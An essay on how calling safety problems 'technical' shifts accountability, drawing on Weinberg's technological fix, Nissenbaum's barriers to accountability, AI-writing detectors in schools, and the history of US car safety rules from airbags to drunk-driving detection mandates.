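# When governance problems are handed to engineers, and what that hides

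## What it means to call a safety problem technical

In everyday usage, a safety problem is technical when engineers are the ones who can solve it. Governments, companies and schools have applied the word to exhaust fumes, car crash injuries, essays that students get from chatbots, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that pursue goals their developers did not want. Engineers can design something in each case, but usually someone must also decide who has to act, who pays, and who is responsible if the design fails. Engineers, philosophers and policy scholars have argued since the 1960s about how far design can replace these decisions.

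A small purchase in Ohio involves both. In December 2025 the Shaker Heights City School District, which serves roughly 4,400 students outside Cleveland, was paying GPTZero about $5,600 for a year's licences for 27 teachers, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). GPTZero makes a detector, a program that judges from the text alone whether AI produced it. John Grady, who teaches at the district's high school, runs every student essay through it. He told NPR that it is "certainly not foolproof" but "gives you something to hang your hat on". TechRound, a technology news site, reports that he also checks editing history, and that about three-quarters of the students whose work shows clear AI use admit it when he asks.

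The detector the district bought estimates whether software wrote an essay. Somebody still has to decide what help a student may use, such as an outline, a translation or corrected grammar. Without that decision, a teacher with a perfect detector would learn only that software had a part in the essay, not whether the student broke a rule. Altavena (2026), in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help*, reports that most states have issued AI guidance for public schools, but that the guidance mostly avoids academic integrity and little of it contains concrete strategies for preventing or detecting cheating.

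The gap matters to students like Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland. Lee V. Gaines reported for NPR that one of Ostovitz's teachers sent her a screenshot from a detector showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment about the music she listens to. Taken literally, that means she was more than twice as likely not to have used it. Her district told Gaines that the teacher had used the tool independently, and that the district does not pay for such software and advises staff not to rely on it. After a meeting, the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI.

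A governance problem is a question of who may do what, who must act, who pays and who answers for failure. Deciding what help students may use is one example. Such a problem is reassigned to engineering when people treat it as a question of what to build or, for a school, what to buy. Reassignment is not necessarily a mistake, and it may be partial. Under a technology-forcing rule, for instance, a legislature demands a result that technology in use cannot yet deliver. The legislature decides who must act but leaves the invention to firms.

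Accountability, the duty to explain an outcome and to bear consequences for it, is easy to lose when a governance problem is handed to engineers. The political scientist Mark Bovens treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the forum can demand an explanation, question it, pass judgement and perhaps impose a sanction. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, take his definition to mean that any working arrangement must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In Ostovitz's case, the student and her family are the obvious forum. The actor is harder to name, because her teacher relied on the score, the district had warned its staff against doing so, and whoever made the detector had not sold the district anything.

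### Weinberg's technological fix

The best-known argument for reassignment came from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the federal nuclear research centre in Tennessee. He proposed the "technological fix", a device or technique meant to remove a social problem without changing people's behaviour or institutions. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that social problems are hard because they arise when many people, each acting alone, behave in ways that society cannot accept. The traditional remedy, which he called social engineering, uses law, schooling, moral appeals and organisation to change what those people want, but people are slow to give up an immediate pleasure for a distant common good. He thought that solving a technological problem takes far fewer decisions, and that mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively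 simple once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy.

He had given another reason in a lecture that April, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). Success in technology is easy to recognise. A hydrogen bomb goes off or it does not. Failures are clear too. The United States spent about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered aircraft and learned that it was too difficult to be worth pursuing. Nobody can say with the same confidence when the air is clean enough or transport convenient enough.

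So Weinberg asked which social problems people could get around by converting them into technological ones. One of his examples was mass production, which had eased poverty without the redistribution that Marxists thought necessary. Another was the hydrogen bomb, which had made large-scale war too dangerous to start and, in his view, had done more for peace than religious leaders who urged people to love their neighbours. A third was the intrauterine device (IUD), which a woman could decide to use once instead of deciding every day to take a contraceptive pill. India was distributing five million IUDs a year in the hope of cutting annual births from 20 million to 13 million.

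Weinberg's most developed example was water. Social engineers wanted people to use less water in California, or to stay in the Midwest rather than move there. Weinberg wanted to desalt seawater with very large nuclear reactors. He calculated that cities such as Los Angeles paid 20 to 25 cents per thousand gallons, while the minimum energy needed for desalting would cost about half a cent, which left some 19 cents for equipment, transport and waste. He also repeated the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's point that a safer car would cut traffic deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than teaching people to drive carefully.

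Two of Weinberg's remarks concern how a problem comes to look technical, and both hold whether or not the fix is a good one. He noticed that an elegant solution draws attention to the problem it solves, and doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running short of energy if nuclear power had not been available. He also urged the government to put its laboratories to work on social problems, partly because the apparatus it had most readily available was built for technology. A detector on sale for about $200 a teacher has a similar effect. It makes it natural to ask whether software wrote an assignment before asking what students should be learning to do themselves.

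Weinberg acknowledged that technological solutions tend to be "incomplete and metastable", stable only until something disturbs them, and are apt "to replace one social problem with another". His prime example was the peace kept by the hydrogen bomb. He first responded by proposing more technology: civil defence to steady the nuclear balance, and a $4 billion-a-year programme of desalting plants to feed poorer countries. But he also conceded that putting a fix into effect takes social action, and that technology "will never replace social engineering". His claim, much more modest than the slogan that outlived him, was that technology can give the social engineer more time and more options.

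### What a fix leaves in place

Critics soon raised a different complaint, that a fix may work and still protect the arrangement that caused the problem. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, traces this complaint to the philosopher Arne Naess, who argued that enthusiasm for fixes favours current ways of life and the interests attached to them, because it involves assumptions about which changes are "reasonable" to ask for. Alan Drengson, another philosopher, added that a short-term fix can hide the deeper source of a problem. Weinberg gave the critics their easiest target. After the 1965 riots in Watts, a largely Black district of Los Angeles, he suggested giving residents free air conditioners, on the theory that rioting goes with hot weather. In his article he lists the idea among "really fanciful" fixes, but Johnston records that he lobbied for air-conditioning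 the slums. Residents would have welcomed cooler flats, but housing, policing and wages in Watts would have stayed the same.

Critics argue that the promise of a technical fix can draw attention away from measures that would weaken the industries concerned, even before the fix is widely used. In *The political economy of technical fixes*, Markusson, Gjefsen and colleagues studied proposals to clean up after fossil fuels while keeping lifestyles and production more or less intact. One was carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at a power station and buries it. When they wrote, one fossil-fuelled power plant was running with the equipment, against roughly 1,500 that the International Energy Agency thought necessary. Markusson and colleagues think the critics' argument is true as far as it goes but too blunt to be much use alone, since it cannot explain which fixes win support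 or when they fail to protect existing industries. Carbon capture, for example, seemed to suit market-minded politics but fitted badly with it, because it needed long-term planning and large investments with no quick profit.

Weinberg would have accepted part of this criticism. Writing on behalf of the water technologists, he said that green lawns and swimming pools were part of the good life, and that an expert had no right to deny them to people if there was another way. For him, the appeal of a technological fix was that it left people alone. But fixes differ in whom they leave alone. Nader's safer car requires nothing new from drivers but a great deal from manufacturers. The IUD, as Weinberg presented it, spared governments the work of persuasion, but the device had to be put inside women. He discussed these women's motivation at length without mentioning their health. Both the car and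 the IUD are technological fixes by his definition, and a critic who objects to all such fixes will miss the difference between them.

### Four barriers to accountability

Weinberg was concerned with whether a fix would work. In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum considered what happens when a computer system fails, and warned that societies which hand important functions to computers would see more and more harms for which nobody is held accountable. She and Cooper, with other colleagues, restated her argument for machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Nissenbaum adopted the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, which requires that somebody's action caused the harm and that the action was faulty. Computing obscures both, and she described four barriers to accountability.

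She called the first "many hands". In a software company, no single person makes all the decisions, and separate groups write separate modules. The product also depends on other firms' programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware instead of the code. Machine learning adds more parties, because a developer often starts from a model that another company trained and uses it for purposes that company never had in mind. The people closest to an accident may have had little to do with the decision that led to it.

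The second barrier is "bugs". If everyone accepts that software contains errors, an error seems unavoidable and therefore nobody's fault. This excuse has become more plausible since 1996, because machine-learning models make statistical mistakes by their nature, and a model that scores 100% usually makes its developers suspect that it has merely memorised its training data. But Cooper and colleagues point out that when new tools make a class of error easy to catch, leaving it in begins to count as negligence.

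The third is the computer as scapegoat. People blame the machine that has taken over a human task, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy, as advertised. When it misses one, the developer can reply that the miss falls within the expected 6%. That reply treats the 6% as a fact of nature, when people decided the margin was good enough and put the system into use.

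The last item on the list is ownership without liability. Software firms claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for them in the licence terms, and some refuse outside audits, citing trade secrecy.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation-therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s, was an earlier example of what concerned Nissenbaum. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a teaching case, applies the four barriers to it and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment afterwards. Better code alone would not have given the agency the information those requirements call for.

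AI detectors in schools do far less damage, but the same barriers exist. In Florida, the Broward County school district has a three-year contract worth over $550,000 with Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection. According to TechRound, Turnitin says that scores of 20% or lower carry less weight and warns schools against punishing students on a score alone. The advice is sound, but it also lets the company point to its warning when a school punishes the wrong student.

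Nissenbaum attributed these barriers to how firms produce software and how institutions adopt it, and did not think software made them inevitable. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for some harms, under which the party best placed to prevent an injury compensates the victim whether or not anyone proves fault. Victims would no longer bear the cost of bad luck, but they would not necessarily get an explanation, so Cooper and colleagues treat accountability, which requires someone to answer for the harm, as separate from liability.

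### When a fix is likely to work

In the journal *Nature* in December 2008, Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University proposed a test that a government could use to decide which problems to give to engineers. They based it on a comparison between vaccinating children and teaching them to read, both of which matter enormously and have been heavily researched. Vaccination has improved steadily, but they wrote that there was no compelling evidence of better results in teaching reading, even over a century.

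They explained the difference with three rules, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out:

1. The technology must itself contain most of the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution. A vaccine takes care of almost every variable that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in a health system as "notoriously dysfunctional" as the American one. A reading method works through a particular teacher with a particular child.
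2. People must be able to judge the effects by relatively clear and uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have had opponents from the beginning, but their results are hard to dispute, and this lets doctors, parents, insurers, manufacturers and regulators coordinate.
3. Research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccines had one two centuries ago, which came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom. No method of teaching reading has won lasting dominance.

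Sarewitz and Nelson said that when a problem does not meet the rules, sponsors of research on it should describe the work honestly, as exploration that may pay off in the long term but has a significant chance of failing, and should not advertise it as a solution.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz show in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no body of theory to draw on and no standard design to improve, so at least two rules were unmet. The correction is fair but mild, because Sarewitz and Nelson were talking about reasonable expectations, and Almudi and colleagues still keep the rules as a way to screen out unpromising routes.

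Markusson and colleagues make the more damaging criticism that the rules suit problems people can isolate and agree about, but offer little where people disagree over what the problem is. Sarewitz and Nelson's own example supports this. Hill recounts in *Three rules for technological fixes* that when they applied their rules to climate change, they favoured research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Such a machine directly reduces the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and anyone can measure the result, but it does nothing about dependence on fossil fuels, which others may see as the problem. The second rule requires an uncontroversial measure, so somebody has to settle that disagreement before engineers can meet it.

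### Four questions to ask of the label

The rules deal mainly with feasibility, which is only one of the things people can take for granted when they call a problem technical. The arguments above lead to four questions to ask when a problem is given that label.

The rules help determine whether something can be built, provided that "built" means working at the accuracy and price its actual use requires. Finding that it can't be built is also useful, as it was for the nuclear aircraft.

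Whether a technical fix counts as a success can depend on who chooses the measure. A detector's maker can report how often it labels a text correctly, but a school might care more about whether its students learn to write, which the detector's accuracy does little to measure. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* argues that choices made during development involve values as well as technique, so the people who will live with a fix should have a say well before it is finished. They do not need to be experts to know which trade-offs they would accept.

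In an interview with Education Week (2024), Victor Lee of Stanford University called the acceptable error rate for detectors "a loaded question" and asked whether schools would accept wrongly labelling or accusing one per cent of students. In a district the size of Shaker Heights, that would be 44 students. An engineer can lower the error rate, or trade false accusations against missed cases, but someone with authority over the school should decide and defend whether 44 is tolerable and what the school owes each of those students.

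*Which other remedies were left out?* Weinberg described his opponents' proposal, using less water, before he argued against it. Often nobody mentions the alternative. For schools, the alternatives include a clear rule on permitted help and more writing done under a teacher's supervision. Both take scarce staff time, whereas an administrator can buy software by approving an invoice. According to Undark (2025), College of the Canyons, a community college in California, had spent a total of over half a million dollars on Turnitin's products by the time it signed its latest contract, for $47,000.

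## Car crashes: from blaming drivers to requiring safer cars, 1965 to 2026

For decades, American officials treated car crashes as a problem of bad driving. Police enforced speed limits, most high schools required driver education, and advertisers and clergy urged motorists to be careful. In the mid-1960s, critics of the car industry argued that many crash deaths were a design problem, and in 1966 Congress subjected carmakers to federal safety rules for the first time. Calling the problem technical increased accountability in this case, because it gave companies new duties. Getting companies to carry them out was much harder. The government first proposed requiring airbags in 1969, but most new cars did not have them until the 1990s.

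### The second collision

Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. People mostly remember its attack on the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair, but Nader also described what safety specialists call the second collision, when the occupants of a crashing car strike the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a ruling on airbags, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit explained that designing for the second collision aims to assure that "when the car stops dead, the passengers don't".

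William Haddon, a physician who had worked in public health in New York State, gave the argument a scientific form. He treated a crash injury as the result of energy reaching the body faster than it could bear, and asked what could be done before, during and after the crash. Preventing driver mistakes was then one of several ways to reduce injuries, and not always the easiest. A collapsible steering column, for example, protects careless drivers as well as careful ones. Haddon became the first head of the federal safety agency and later ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions* that the institute helped shift discussion from avoiding crashes to surviving them, which put less responsibility on drivers and more on carmakers.

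The sociologist Joseph Gusfield later introduced two terms that help explain this change. In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of drinking and driving, he distinguished causal responsibility, for bringing a problem about, from political responsibility, for doing something about it. The two can fall on different people, so even if bad driving causes crashes, drivers need not be the ones who must prevent the deaths. Nader and Haddon could therefore accept that drivers make mistakes, as long as they showed that manufacturers could prevent many of the resulting deaths and that nobody was making them do it.

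The evidence on causes turned out to favour the older view, which blamed drivers. Investigators for a federal survey published in 2008 attributed 130 of 5,471 crashes, or 2.4%, to the condition of the vehicle, mainly its tyres and brakes, and about 95% to drivers or road conditions. Mashaw and Harfst (2017) cite these figures in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a history of American car safety regulation. Safer design can still help, because replacing a rigid steering column can save the driver even in a crash the column did not cause. But the figures do weaken the case for relying on recalls of defective cars, where the government ended up putting much of its effort.

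### A dummy at 30 miles per hour

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously. The Act gave a new agency, the forerunner of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), power to set safety standards for all new vehicles. Every standard had to be practicable, objective and necessary for safety, and Congress meant safety to take priority over cost. According to the Ninth Circuit's 1978 ruling on truck brakes, *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, manufacturers had to certify that their vehicles complied, and risked civil fines of up to $800,000 if they certified falsely or not at all. They also had to recall or repair non-complying vehicles at their own expense.

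The Act therefore established who had to take action and who would be held responsible for failure. Buyers presumably ended up paying for the safety standards, which NHTSA estimated cost about $839 per car by the 2001 model year.

The agency's most ambitious early standard was number 208, on protecting the people inside the car. The 1967 version required seat belts, but Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, report that by 1970 only 25 to 30% of motorists were known to wear them. In July 1969 the agency proposed requiring "passive restraints", which protect occupants without any action on their part. It had airbags in mind. A sensor detects the sudden deceleration, gas fills a bag in front of the occupant, and the bag deflates, all within half a second.

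In November 1970 the agency issued a rule requiring carmakers to provide passive protection for the front seats by 1 July 1973 and for every seat by 1 July 1974. The rule was a performance standard, meaning that it specified a measurable result and let carmakers choose how to achieve it. In the main test, a car carrying a dummy ran head-on into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, and the forces on the dummy had to stay within limits meant to represent survivable injury. Carmakers replied that only an airbag could meet the standard and that the agency was therefore prescribing a technology.

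Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers took the agency to court. By then the agency had moved the first deadline to August 1973, to fit the industry's model year, and had allowed alternatives to full passive protection until August 1975. The Sixth Circuit accepted that the agency could require devices that still needed development, as long as it reconsidered the timetable if they were not ready, but it objected to the crash-test dummy.

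NHTSA had already conceded that its specification for the test dummy was inadequate and that differences between dummies could affect the results. In the meantime, it promised not to penalise a company whose car passed the company's own properly conducted test but failed the government's, if differences between the dummies could explain the failure. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation*, the court held that the dummy was not "objective", as the Act required. According to a later NHTSA letter, the court also told the agency to delay the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued a proper specification. One judge wrote separately that he could not agree that the standard was invalid.

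The carmakers had a fair point, because a company that faces fines for false certification needs to know whether a car will pass before selling it. But the fault was in the test dummy, and the agency could correct it without changing anything about airbags. Sarewitz and Nelson's rule that people must be able to judge a technology by clear criteria is hard to meet even when everybody agrees on the goal. Nobody in the case disputed that fewer people should die in crashes, but the agency still needed a dummy that gave consistent readings in repeated tests.

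### The interlock

The problem with the dummy affected airbags, automatic belts and padded interiors. But the ruling left in place one of the interim alternatives, the ignition interlock, which the judges presumably did not intend. The interlock prevented the engine from starting until the driver and any front-seat passenger had fastened their belts. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, had championed it. The agency had opposed it, and in 1971 had ruled that a device that forces people to act was not passive. The agency offered the interlock as an option only after President Nixon met Ford officials and political pressure followed.

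Carmakers fitted seat-belt interlocks to their 1974 models. Safety campaigners estimated that the device might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers complained to Congress in large numbers, and in 1974 Congress prohibited the agency from requiring interlocks or any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

The interlock was quite sensible as engineering. Cars already had belts that worked, and the remaining problem was that people did not wear them. Weinberg had hoped that technology would spare people from changing their habits, but the interlock used technology to make them change. An airbag would have worked without the driver doing anything. Because the court had blocked airbags but left the interlock in place, the public first experienced the new policy in the form most likely to annoy people.

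### Proof from the road

The same 1974 law strengthened recalls by requiring manufacturers to repair defects for free, doubling fines and giving NHTSA the power to issue subpoenas and inspect factories. Court decisions also pushed the agency toward recalls. It lost six of the ten court cases about its rules between 1968 and 1978, but judges let it order a recall by showing that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times, without proving that anyone had been in an accident.

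Mashaw and Harfst think that the courts had set a nearly impossible condition for new rules. The Act allowed companies to sue once a standard was final, before they had to comply. Judges then asked for real-world evidence that the technology was feasible. But NHTSA was requiring safety devices because carmakers were installing few of them, so it had little experience on the road to cite. If the court struck down the rule, carmakers lost their reason to install the device, and NHTSA never got the evidence.

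Their main example is *Paccar*. NHTSA wanted heavy trucks to stop faster without locking their wheels or swerving out of a 12-foot lane. Its 1970 proposal required them to stop from 60 miles per hour within 217 feet. After repeated objections, the agency relaxed the limit to 245 feet, then 258, 277 and finally 293. Most manufacturers said they needed antilock brakes, in which a small computer on each axle senses that a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake. In 1978 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the agency needed better evidence from vehicles already using antilock brakes before it could enforce such a requirement.

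The ruling had the effect that Mashaw and Harfst describe. One American manufacturer, A-C Sparkplug, went from making about 180,000 antilock units a year to about 500 by 1984. The evidence came instead from Europe, which had 1.5 million units by 1991, and Australia, which had 900,000. Manufacturers there reported that the units were generally reliable. NHTSA required antilock brakes on heavy vehicles in 1995. In 2009 it adopted a stopping distance close to the one it had proposed almost forty years earlier.

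Yet the judges in *Paccar* were asking for evidence about brakes that were already in use and failing. The standard had been in force for trucks since March 1975. A freight company that checked its trailers found that 65% of the antilock devices malfunctioned, and a later check found 48%. General Motors found that 59% were not working. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Some drivers disconnected the warning lights, and Greyhound disconnected the antilock system on its new buses. When the antilock failed, the more powerful front brakes that came with the system could make a truck more dangerous than an old one.

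NHTSA admitted in court that more than a year after the standard took effect, it had done no compliance testing. It had tested only three of the new tractor-trailers in service. The court thought, reasonably, that the agency had a duty to find out whether its own rule was making the roads more dangerous. The judges struck down only some of the standard's road-test requirements for trucks and trailers, according to Levin (1978), *FMVSS INTERPRETATION*, a letter from NHTSA to a trailer manufacturer.

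The mistake was giving the agency no practical way to collect the evidence. A court could have let it require the brakes on a limited number of trucks, followed by inspections, before extending the rule to the rest. The agency could also have proposed this itself. It had the power to commission research, but hardly used it to get the evidence.

### How airbags came back

The fight over passive restraints resumed in 1977, when Transportation Secretary Brock Adams ordered carmakers to phase them in, starting with large cars of the 1982 model year. Some challengers thought he had no authority to issue the order. Nader, who also challenged it, thought Adams had allowed far too much time. A federal appeals court upheld the order against both challenges in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* in 1979. In *Did Safer Really Have to Be Later for Big Cars?*, Nader complained of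 the judge's "shallow cavalier quality". The ruling counts against the view that the courts of the 1970s would never let NHTSA force a technology.

President Reagan took office in 1981 promising relief to a car industry that was losing money and jobs, and his administration withdrew the rule. It argued that the rule might not make anybody safer. Most carmakers planned to comply by installing automatic seat belts that occupants could unbuckle, and drivers who had hated the interlock would probably unbuckle them.

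This exposed a weakness in the performance standard. A test dummy stays in whatever belt an engineer puts around it, so a detachable belt could pass the test and still fail to protect a driver who unbuckled it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted that this might justify changing the rule but not abandoning it. NHTSA had not explained why it did not require either airbags or automatic belts that the occupant could not simply unbuckle, though both were available. The Court held unanimously that withdrawing the rule was arbitrary.

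Reagan's appointees could also stop a rule more quietly by asking for more research. Raymond Peck, a former coal lobbyist who ran NHTSA from 1981 to 1983, received a proposal for rear-seat hooks costing a dollar a car. An engineer told the political scientist Marissa Golden that Peck kept sending the proposal back and asking for a hook that cost 97 cents. Another employee told her that "everything was researched to death". An official who says the engineering needs more work can leave a safety measure undecided indefinitely without having to defend rejecting it, and courts are reluctant to make an agency act.

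After *State Farm*, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole reissued the rule in 1984. It required carmakers to phase in passive restraints from 1986 to 1989 and gave extra credit for airbags. But the requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states containing two-thirds of the American population had passed seat-belt laws that met certain criteria.

So carmakers had a reason to campaign for laws that placed the duty on drivers. Safety groups wanted belt laws too, but tried to have them worded so that they would not count towards the two-thirds needed to cancel the rule. Many states passed belt laws, but not enough to cancel it. In Gusfield's terms, the two sides were fighting over political responsibility, and the result was that carmakers and drivers each accepted some of it. About 14% of occupants wore belts in 1983, nearly 80% two decades later, and 88.5% in 2015.

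Ford chose to comply by installing airbags, and other manufacturers followed. Newspapers reported on people who had walked away from terrible crashes, buyers began to ask for airbags, and manufacturers competed over how many they could fit. The industry had long believed that safety did not sell, but within a few years it was using airbags to attract buyers.

### Recalls and familiar technology

NHTSA meanwhile shifted toward recalls. It oversaw recalls of about 15 million vehicles between 1966 and 1970 and over 39 million between 1976 and 1980. In some recent years, recalls have covered more vehicles than Americans bought new. Recalls are popular and courts rarely overturn them, but their effect on safety is largely unknown. One statistical study suggested that a recall cuts accidents in the affected model by about a tenth, although critics doubted that it had ruled out other explanations.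 Because few crashes start with a defect, the total benefit is unlikely to be large.

When NHTSA began issuing important rules again after 2000, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing. One example is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. By the 2006 model year it was in 29% of new light vehicles, and manufacturers planned to have it in 71% by 2011. In 2007 NHTSA required it in all new light vehicles after a short phase-in. About 98% of systems already met the technical standard. The agency credited the rule with preventing between 1,547 and 2,534 deaths a year, assuming that manufacturers would otherwise have stopped at 71%. Mashaw and Harfst think nearly all manufacturers would have reached full installation between 2012 and 2015 anyway.

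A rule like this can still be useful, since it extends protection to buyers of the cheapest cars and brings it forward by a few years. But carmakers still choose which technology to develop, and the agency only requires the slower ones to adopt it.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes that NHTSA retreated. He told Congress in 2013 that the agency had kept issuing a substantial number of rules and that its recalls did not rise after its defeats in court. By his own count, final rule documents fell from an average of 49 a year in 1967–76 to 19 in 1977–86, but he looks at a longer period and a wider range of cases. Mashaw and Harfst reply that one can learn little about what the rules require by counting documents. NHTSA reported in 2004 that safety standards had added little cost or weight to cars between 1974 and 1986, because no major new ones took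 effect. That report is better evidence of whether the agency kept demanding new technology than the number of documents is.

### What the delay cost

Mashaw and Harfst believe that the long delay over airbags cost thousands of lives. The technology was ready for mass production years before carmakers installed it widely, and without a rule hardly anybody bought it. Industry representatives say instead that manufacturers developed most modern safety features voluntarily, in response to what customers wanted. Some evidence supports this. Surveys showed growing public concern about car safety in the late 1970s and early 1980s, before Dole's decision, and a carmaker had begun to mention safety in mass advertising.

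Demand brought airbags back and made them spread fast once people had seen them work, but that demand arose only after regulation had put enough airbags on the road. Ford was complying with a federal rule that gave extra credit for airbags, and Mashaw and Harfst argue that the airbag industry might have disappeared without NHTSA's persistence.

The number of lives lost to the delay is harder to establish. NHTSA estimates that airbags saved 2,473 people in 2002, when many older cars still lacked them. In the 1970s far fewer people wore belts, so an airbag would often have been their only protection. On those figures, a decade's delay could easily have led to thousands of deaths. However, early airbags might have been less effective or caused injuries, and Mashaw and Harfst themselves call the later mandate for passenger-side airbags a "fiasco". Seat belts saved 14,570 people in 2002, nearly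 six times as many as airbags. If the interlock would really have saved 10,000 lives a year, Congress's decision to get rid of it may have led to more deaths than any other.

Most of the long fall in the death rate had other causes, such as better roads, better trauma care and less drunk driving. NHTSA's researchers estimated that nearly three-quarters of it would have happened without the safety technologies they studied. They also estimated that without those technologies, 1.96 vehicle occupants would have died for every 100 million miles driven in 2012. The actual figure was 0.82, so by their estimate the technologies removed more than half of the risk that remained after the other improvements. Regulation was responsible for only part of this reduction, because carmakers had introduced some of the technologies voluntarily and belts work only when people wear them.

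The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, cited by Lee and colleagues, offer one explanation for why NHTSA did not hold carmakers to its deadlines. NHTSA could postpone its deadlines itself, whereas the agency in charge of exhaust emissions needed Congress to do so. A company that objected to a safety deadline therefore had good reason to keep asking for a delay. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is only part of the answer, because airbags also required carmakers and their suppliers to develop a complicated system together.

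### Emergency braking and drunk drivers

NHTSA has since tried to require more than familiar equipment. Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an obstacle and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2015, ten carmakers promised to make it standard, and in 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require it. Some form of it is now in 90% of new cars, according to a *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups. But many of those systems fall well short of the rule NHTSA issued in 2024, which requires them to work at up to 90 miles per hour and avoid hitting cars and pedestrians in a series of increasingly difficult tests. Large manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply.

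On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving carmakers until 1 September 2031 to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency issues a final rule changing it, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound settled. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light.

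Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety call the delay unnecessary. They point out that manufacturers originally had more than five years to comply, and that the government is meanwhile hurrying to approve self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. Another good argument, which they do not make, is that tests of 2025 models are weak evidence of what companies could sell in 2029, when they have to comply. However, a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash, and NHTSA has only begun to ask for data on this. It failed to collect such data on truck brakes in the 1970s, and the court was right to criticise it. The case for two more years depends on what the new data show.

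In 2021 Congress also ordered NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that can detect a drunk or otherwise impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. The system has to work passively, without the driver blowing into a tube. The final rule was due by 15 November 2024. That January, NHTSA (2024) issued an advance notice asking for information, which drew more than 3,000 comments, but it has not yet proposed a standard. In *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, an opinion column critical of the mandate, Fix (2026) confirmed in late October that there were still no regulations.

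The problem is large enough to justify the effort. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all traffic deaths. But in its February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), NHTSA said it knew of no commercially available product that could detect alcohol both accurately and passively. It also worried that cars would wrongly treat sober drivers as drunk. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and NHTSA warned that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes.

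This seems too low. One error in every thousand trips would be 227 million errors a year, nearly all involving sober drivers, because nearly all drivers are sober. The report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If the system checked every trip and caught almost all of these, nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. As with detectors in schools, somebody has to decide what error rate is tolerable, which here means how many sober people may be stranded for each drunk driver stopped. NHTSA says it has not made a final decision on the accuracy it would require.

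NHTSA also faces the same difficulty it had with the crash-test dummy, because it needs a repeatable test to write an objective standard. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it still has to find out how conditions inside a car affect the sensors. It cannot do this research on production cars because none have the sensors, and manufacturers have little reason to install them before they know what the standard will be.

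The mandate has survived politically. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off its funding, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026), and a bill to repeal it was still in committee when CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* reported on it. Soon after Morrison took over NHTSA, two of the mandate's supporters in Congress asked him to implement it fully (Dingell and Lujan, *Dingell Lujan Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, 2025). But the agency has fewer people to do the work. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 by January 2026, and it had 19 overdue or unfinished rules at the last public count, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

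Gusfield wrote his book about drunk drivers, and few people doubt that they cause these deaths. Congress wanted carmakers to help prevent the deaths, but it ordered NHTSA to issue a standard, and manufacturers do not have to install anything until the agency does. The law allows an extension of up to three years if a standard cannot yet meet the requirements of the 1966 Act, which would move the deadline to November 2027. In the meantime, the Transportation Secretary has to send Congress a report every year explaining why there is no rule.

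## Emissions law and the catalytic converter, 1970 to 1981

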